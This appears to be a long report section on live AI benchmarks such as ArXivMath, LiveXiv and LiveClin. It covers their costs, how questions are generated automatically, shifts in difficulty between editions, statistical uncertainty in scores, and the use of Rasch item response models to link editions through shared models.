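Formal proofs can cost still more. Dekoninck and colleagues cite specialised systems for writing proofs in Lean that can cost over $50 per problem. At that price, running one on the 53 problems of ArXivLean's September edition would cost more than $2,650.

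LiveClin's multiple-choice questions cost far less per response. If an update covered the same 26 models as the first edition, the $5,000 budget would be about three cents per response. The high cost in mathematics comes from long reasoning and repeated use of software, which are part of what the test is meant to measure.

The published costs exclude some staff time. Before releasing results, Dekoninck and colleagues try to reproduce the scores that developers report and investigate any differences. They repeat failed requests and exclude a model if its service fails too often. In August 2026 they also had to move all the models to their developers' own coding programs. A language model can help with some of this work, but a person still has to decide whether a low score is due to the model or a faulty connection.

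### Which costs automation has reduced

Automation has greatly reduced the cost of writing questions. Wang and colleagues measured this using 200 case reports, comparing questions that physicians wrote with those OpenAI's o3 wrote. In some versions, o3 also served as a critic that sent questions back for revision and a judge that rejected faulty ones. A question counted as trivial if three weaker models all answered it correctly.

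| Question writer | Cost per 100 case reports | Time | Passed physicians' check | Trivial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | $4,534 | 189 working hours | 92.5% | 38.5% |
| o3 alone | $35 | 8 minutes | 84.5% | 16.5% |
| o3 with a critic | $222 | 27 minutes | 93.0% | 5.5% |
| o3 with a critic and a judge | $244 | 33 minutes | 89.5% | 5.5% |

With the critic, o3's questions were about as accurate as the physicians' and much less often trivial, at about a twentieth of the cost. The pass rate fell when Wang and colleagues added the judge. They attribute the drop to physicians checking more strictly once they had the judge's notes. Physicians passed 98.4% of the questions the judge approved.

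The total saving is smaller, because the table does not include the physicians' check. In the first edition, the check cost about $20 for each of the 2,150 case reports that entered the pipeline, eight times as much as generating the questions at the table's rate. Generating and checking together cost about $22 per case report, compared with $45 for having physicians write the questions, so automation cut the cost by about half. Physicians' questions should probably go through the same check, since 7.5% of them failed, and the saving would then be larger.

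LiveXiv avoids this expense by generating its questions without human involvement, though some labels are wrong as a result. Automation makes it easy to produce 16,000 questions a month, but testing 17 models on all of them takes more than 270,000 responses. Shabtay and colleagues therefore propose rerunning only three to five models on each new version.

LemmaBench also needs people mainly for quality control. According to *LemmaBench*, mathematicians have to recheck the judge model's decisions only when the judge changes, which would keep the cost of regular updates low. The main judge changed from GPT-5 in the first two batches to GPT-5.5 in the third, so by this rule a new check was due in April 2026. *LemmaBench* reports the April scores without that check, on the expectation that the newer judge is at least about as reliable as the old one.

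## Distribution shift and comparing scores across editions

Replacing a benchmark's questions keeps them newer than the models' training data, but scores from different months then come from different tests. If one model gets 73% on a January edition and another gets 66% on a June edition, the second model may be weaker, or June's questions may have been harder. Researchers call a change in the topics, difficulty or form of the questions a distribution shift. The easiest way to make the scores comparable is to run both models on the newest edition. That isn't possible if a developer has withdrawn one of the models, and it is expensive if a leaderboard has dozens of models.

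### What changes between editions

The mix of topics can affect a model's average score because the model may do better in some fields than in others. In LiveXiv's first version, GPT-4o correctly answered 50.7% of the questions about tables in signal-processing papers and 62.3% of those in systems-and-control papers. Shabtay and colleagues added four fields of physics in the second version, so the two versions' averages cover different mixes of papers.

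The mix of question types changes too. In version 1, about 24% of the table questions required reading something from the table and 44% required arithmetic. In version 2 the shares were 16% and 48%. Models score lower on arithmetic, so the average should fall even if each type stays equally hard. Applying version 1's average for each type to version 2's mix lowers the overall average from 45.1% to 43.9%, close to the actual version 2 average of 44.0%. The match is this close partly by luck, because version 2 also included two more models.

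Changing the model that writes the questions can have a larger effect. Three models each wrote a set of questions for version 3. On tables, the tested models averaged 52.5% on the set by Qwen2-VL-72B, but 44.5% and 41.7% on the other two. Shabtay and colleagues suspect that Qwen wrote easier questions. MathArena's benchmarks have also changed writers, with ArXivMath switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 and BrokenArXiv switching to GPT-6.1 Sol in September.

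Builders also change the rules for choosing papers and running the models. ArXivMath changed both in August, so a difference between a model's June and August scores could come from the new selection rules or the new tools. On an earlier MathArena benchmark of mathematical programming problems, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50% when Dekoninck and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 20 to 200. The choice of coding program seems to matter much less, as Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 40.4% and 42.7% on the August questions in three programs.

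### Source papers written with AI

The papers that supply the questions are also changing. In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap response to AI. According to its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". ArXivMath's October edition is the first to draw on papers submitted under the limit.

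More papers with little substance would not necessarily make ArXivMath easier, because its first filter already rejects most papers. A benchmark that accepts most papers is less protected against becoming easier in this way.

AI also helps to find some of the new results. Dekoninck and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Johannes Schmitt on an inequality "discovered and proved in collaboration with AI". Suppose a mathematician had found the lantern-graph theorem with Model B's help. An item from that paper would suit Model B unusually well, because the model had already helped to reach the answer, and would be unfair to models that had no part in the research. Model B could have this advantage even if it had memorised nothing and its training data ended long before the paper appeared, so checking dates would not reveal it.

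If AI finds a growing share of published results, a growing share of test items will be questions that some AI system has already answered. Scores could then rise from one edition to the next without any model improving. Scores could also fall if AI quickly settles the easier open questions and leaves only the hard ones for later editions.

Restoring ArXivMath's old rule against papers that mention AI use would remove a growing part of mathematics from the test, and would still admit papers whose authors used AI without disclosing it. A builder could instead record which model, if any, each paper's authors used, and report each model's score with and without the papers it was used for.

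### Three months of MathArena scores

The three latest editions of ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv follow the new selection rules, so their scores should be easier to compare than those from before August.

| Model | ArXivMath: Aug. | Sept. | Oct. | BrokenArXiv: Aug. | Sept. | Oct. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
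| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

Kimi's score on ArXivMath fell from 64.9% in August to 45.7% in October. This may be a sign of leakage or much harder questions, but chance could also explain part of the fall. If we treat the 57 August questions as independent, the standard error of that month's score is √(0.649 × 0.351 / 57), or 6.3 points. The published error margins imply that the October edition has 47 questions, which gives a standard error of 7.3 points. The standard error of the difference is √(6.3² + 7.3²), or 9.6 points, so a 95% interval for the 19-point fall runs from just above 0 to 38 points.

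Dekoninck and colleagues give Kimi a smaller margin of error for October. Kimi answered each question twice that month, and their formula treats all 94 attempts as independent. The two attempts at a question aren't independent, because a question that is too hard for Kimi the first time will probably be too hard the second time. Using the smaller margin would put the drop in Kimi's score between 3 and 35 points. The correct interval is wider than that, but narrower than the one based on the larger margin.

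Kimi's fall is also the largest of the ten changes from August to October in the table. Even if nothing had changed, ten independent results would have a 40% chance of including at least one that passed the usual 5% significance test.

The other four models lost about 4 points on average on ArXivMath, so the October questions may have been slightly harder. That would leave about 15 points of Kimi's fall unexplained. Leakage could account for them if Kimi had trained on the August and September papers but not on October's, but Kimi lost only 6 points on BrokenArXiv, which takes its items from the same months' papers. The most plausible explanation is chance combined with somewhat harder questions.

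The formula for the standard error works poorly for scores near 100%. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 55 correct answers out of 57 in August, and MathArena's interval for that score runs from 91.7% to 101.3%, even though no score can exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for extreme scores, runs from 88% to 99%.

Editions of this size can show only large shifts. For a model that scores about 65%, reliably detecting a 5-point change at the earlier threshold of 2.8 standard errors would require about 1,400 questions in each edition. Comparing two models within one edition is more precise, because both answer the same questions and a hard set tends to lower both scores.

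### Stable averages and unrepresentative samples

LiveXiv has enough questions to show smaller shifts. Shabtay and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by counting how many models answered it correctly. The distribution of difficulty was about the same in versions 1 and 2, both for questions about figures and for questions about tables.

The average score on figures rose from 47.1% in version 1 to 50.8% in version 3. The original 17 models averaged 49.0% on version 3, so they account for only about half of this rise. The rest came from Pixtral and Molmo, which joined in version 2 and scored 71.5% and 61.9% on version 3. A benchmark's average is therefore comparable over time only if it covers the same models. Even the original models' rise of about two points may reflect an unusual batch of papers, since all 16,328 questions in version 1 came from 250 papers.

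A benchmark can also be stable without being representative. To keep common conditions from dominating LiveClin, Wang and colleagues aimed for 20 cases from each of 72 disease groups and favoured different diagnoses within each group. Using the same quotas every time should make editions easier to compare, but it gives a group of rare diseases as much weight as a group that doctors see every day. Case reports add to this skew, since doctors often publish a case because it is unusual.

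The best model's score of 35.7% on LiveClin is a poor guide to how the model would do in an ordinary clinic. Suppose a model solves 60% of the cases in a common disease group and 20% in a rare one. Weighting the groups equally gives a score of 40%, but if 95% of patients belong to the common group, weighting by patients gives 58%. A user could reweight LiveClin's groups by patients, but that would not make the individual cases more typical.

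### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A plain average treats all questions as interchangeable, which Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, calls an assumption that is almost never true. Educational testers have long used item response theory to avoid it. This is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two:

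P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

This lets us compare the two models from the start of this section. Suppose every question in the January edition has a difficulty of 0 and every question in the June edition has a difficulty of 0.8. Model X scored 73% in January, so its ability is 1. Model Y scored 66% in June, so its ability is about 0.65 above that edition's difficulty, or 1.45. Y has the higher ability despite its lower score. The Rasch model also predicts what each would have scored on the other edition.

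| | January edition (difficulty 0) | June edition (difficulty 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Model X (ability 1) | 73% | 55% (predicted) |
| Model Y (ability 1.45) | 81% (predicted) | 66% |

The result depends on knowing that June's questions are 0.8 harder, which cannot be determined from the scores of X and Y alone. The scores would be the same if the two editions were equally hard and Model Y were weaker. Measuring the difference in difficulty requires linking, which uses something the editions share to place both on one scale.

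School exams often share questions, which examiners can use to compare groups of students who took different exams. A live benchmark cannot safely compare models across editions this way, because a repeated question has been public since it first appeared and newer models may have trained on it. Those models would then do better on the repeated questions than on the new ones, which would make the new questions look harder than they are and give the newer models too much credit for solving them.

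The editions can share models instead. Suppose Model Z takes both tests and scores 62% in January and 43% in June. By the Rasch formula, its ability is 0.5 above the difficulty of the January questions and 0.3 below that of the June questions. Z has not changed, so the June questions must be 0.8 harder.

Linking removes the bias from unequal editions but not the random error. With 50 questions per edition, the standard error of each ability estimate in this example would be about 0.3. Even with a perfect link, Model Y's lead of 0.45 would then be about one standard error of the difference. The error in Z's two scores would make that standard error larger.

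### Rerunning a few models on LiveXiv

Shabtay and colleagues use shared models to avoid running every model on each new version of LiveXiv. They decide first how many old models they can afford to rerun, usually three to five, and then proceed as follows:

1. They rank the old version's questions by estimated difficulty and pick as many questions as there are models to rerun, evenly spaced between the 5th and 95th percentiles. With three models, they pick an easy, a middling and a hard question.
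2. For each of these questions, they choose the model with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how much a response reveals about the question's difficulty.
3. They run the chosen models, and any models new to the benchmark, on the whole new version.
4. They fit the Rasch model to all responses so far, old and new. This gives an ability for every model and a difficulty for every question.
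5. For each model they did not rerun, they calculate its chance of answering each new question correctly. The average of these chances is its predicted score.

In the Rasch model, the Fisher information is P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of a correct answer. It is 0.25 if P is 50% but 0.09 if P is 90%, because a nearly certain response adds little information. The rule therefore selects a strong model for the hard question and a weak one for the easy question. If two models are about equally informative, the researchers take the cheaper one.

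Shabtay and colleagues tested the method on versions 2 to 4, for which they had the real scores. They tried rerunning 3, 5, 8 and 12 models and concluded that three or five were generally enough to predict both the remaining scores and the ranking of all 19 models. Predictions for a single field, such as robotics, were less accurate than those for a whole version, because errors on individual questions cancel out more in a larger set. Prediction errors also grew, especially on tables, when they included the version 3 questions that involved Qwen, and they dropped Qwen from the next version.

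As a stress test, they made a version from papers published in 2010. They reran five models and used their scores on this version to predict scores on version 1. The predictions were again accurate, so the method can evidently work despite large changes in the literature. But the questions kept the same form, so the test does not show that the method would work for a new kind of task. The problem with Qwen's questions suggests that changing how the questions are made can do more harm than 14 years of changes in the papers.

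### MathArena's expected performance

Few models have taken every MathArena benchmark, and a plain average of the available results would favour models that skipped a hard one. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore report an expected performance, which uses a model's real score on each active question it has attempted and a prediction for each question it has not. The predictions come from an extended version of the Rasch model:

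P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − β))

The additional number, α, describes how sharply a question separates strong from weak models. If a question has a difficulty of 1 and an α of 2, models with abilities of 0 and 2 have a 12% and an 88% chance of answering correctly. If α is 0.5, their chances are 38% and 62%, so the responses are weaker evidence of which model is better. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate α for each question from all their results, including those on retired benchmarks.

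DeepSeek V4.1 has no complete result on ArXivLean, the hardest of the three benchmarks, and averages about 46% on the 320 active questions of the other two. Its expected performance, which includes predictions for missing results, is 40.5%. This implies a predicted score of about 9% on ArXivLean's 53 questions. Leaving out ArXivLean would have raised DeepSeek's average by about five points.

To test the predictions, Dekoninck and colleagues hid one benchmark result at a time and predicted it from the model's other results. Over 258 tests, the average error was 5.53 points. An error of that size on ArXivLean would change DeepSeek's expected performance by only 0.8 points, because ArXivLean contributes a seventh of the active questions. But for a model with few measured results, expected performance could be off by several points.

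Errors of a few points matter most at the top of the ranking. GPT-6.1 Sol has an expected performance of 80.6%, with a 95% interval from 78.2% to 83.0%, and GPT-6 Astra has 77.8%, with an interval from 73.4% to 82.2%. The intervals come from 1,000 simulated repeats of the evaluation on the same questions, so they leave out the uncertainty from drawing a different set of papers. The simulations also assume that the statistical model is correct.

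Expected performance refers to the questions active at the time. When the August questions retire, every model's figure will change even though the models have not, so 80% in October 2026 would not mean the same as 80% in January 2027. To show progress over time, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate how old models would score on the current questions. They estimate 17.6% for o4-mini, the best model of May 2025.

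### One ability or several

LiveXiv's and MathArena's methods both represent each model's ability with a single number, so a model with a higher number should have a better chance on every question. The MathArena scores contradict this. In October, Gemini 4 Argon beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by 37 points on ArXivMath but lost to it by 18 points on BrokenArXiv. Argon is evidently better at finding answers, while Kimi is less likely to claim a proof of a false statement.

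Expected performance reduces the problem by using real scores wherever they exist, but it still depends on which benchmarks are chosen. Dekoninck and colleagues recalculated the ranking several times, leaving out one family of benchmarks each time. Seven of the top ten models stayed in the top ten throughout, and one model moved by six places. Removing α from the formula hardly changed the ranking, so the ranking depends more on the choice of benchmarks than on α.

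A possible remedy is to estimate several abilities for each model. Shang, Tang and He (2026) tested this in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* on 11 sets of questions, including sets on mathematics and on facts from Wikipedia. Their method uses the text of a new question to estimate which abilities it requires, so it can predict whether a model will answer correctly before any model has seen the question. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

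With several abilities, the method was better than a Rasch-style model at predicting which models would answer a given question correctly. It also did well at predicting which questions a given model would get right when the new questions came from the same set as the old ones. When they came from a different set, the AUC was often close to 0.5. Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of their results, so even these figures describe the more predictable cases.

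This suggests that predicted scores on a live benchmark are most reliable while the form of the test stays the same. After a change like ArXivMath's in August 2026, rerunning all the models would be safer.

### Models that change or disappear

Models tested on both editions can link the two only if they behave the same way on each. On LiveXiv's figure questions, 14 of the original 17 models improved between versions 1 and 3 and two fell by less than 2 points, but GPT-4o fell from 60.3% to 50.8%. Adding the other models' average gain to GPT-4o's version 1 score would have overestimated its version 3 score by about 12 points.

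One possible reason is that GPT-4o lost an advantage, since it wrote all the questions in version 1 but only one of the three sets in version 3. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4o, which runs on the company's own servers. The Rasch model cannot represent either possibility, because it assigns GPT-4o a single ability across all versions.

A tester's settings can have the same effect on scores as a change in the model. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 did poorly on a set of hard competition problems, although it was nearly perfect on an easier set. Its score improved significantly when they switched to a setting that Anthropic had deprecated. If a poorly chosen setting lowered the score of one of only three linking models, the new edition would look harder than it was.

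After a developer withdraws a model, LiveXiv's method can still predict the model's score on new versions from its existing ability estimate. But nobody can check these predictions, and they become less certain with time. If the builders link each edition only to the one before, the errors accumulate. Suppose each link has a standard error of 0.1 on the ability scale. Connecting ten monthly editions takes nine links, so the standard error grows to 0.1 × √9, or 0.3. For a model that scores 73%, that is about 6 percentage points.

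Models with downloadable weights are the best choice for linking, because a builder can keep the weights and run the same model again years later. But they become less useful as the questions get harder. A model that solves 2% of an edition provides less than a tenth as much information per question as one that solves 50%.

Linking also assumes that leaked answers did not raise the shared models' scores on the older edition. Suppose Model Z had trained on some of the January papers and scored 70% on that edition instead of 62%. The June questions would then look 1.15 harder than January's instead of 0.8, and Model Y's ability would appear to be 1.8 instead of 1.45. Y's predicted score on the January edition would rise from 81% to 86%, although Y had no leaked answers. To avoid this, a builder can link the editions with models whose training data end before the older edition's papers appeared.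 Such models tend to be older and weaker, which makes the links less informative.

### How many linking models are enough

Three to five models may be enough to predict average scores on LiveXiv, but they are too few to show whether a new edition changes the scale in other ways. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines this problem in an audit of the evidence behind forecasts of AI progress. One of its cases is the move between two versions of a test by METR, an independent evaluator. The test estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate.

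Costa took the seven systems tested on both versions, plotted their new results against their old ones on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version had multiplied every system's result by the same factor. The slope was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that slope, if one system could complete tasks twice as long as another could on the old version, it would complete tasks 2.3 times as long on the new one. Some of the apparent progress between the two systems would then come from the change of test.

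The other case compares MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six shared models. The slope was 1.31 in raw percentages but 0.98 on the log-odds scale that the Rasch model uses. This is consistent with MMLU-Pro being harder by a constant amount on that scale, but six models are too few to confirm it. Costa calculates that both comparisons could reliably detect only slopes that differed from 1 by about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 shared models, if their scores were as noisy and as widely spread as those in the audit.

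LiveXiv's models answer thousands of questions, so their scores are less noisy than this, and the selection rule spreads the shared models across the range of ability. Fewer shared models may therefore be enough. But more questions would not show whether a new edition affects some models' scores differently from others. GPT-4o's fall stands out only because 16 other models took both versions. With three shared models, one of them GPT-4o, it would have been hard to tell whether GPT-4o's change or that of the other two was unusual.
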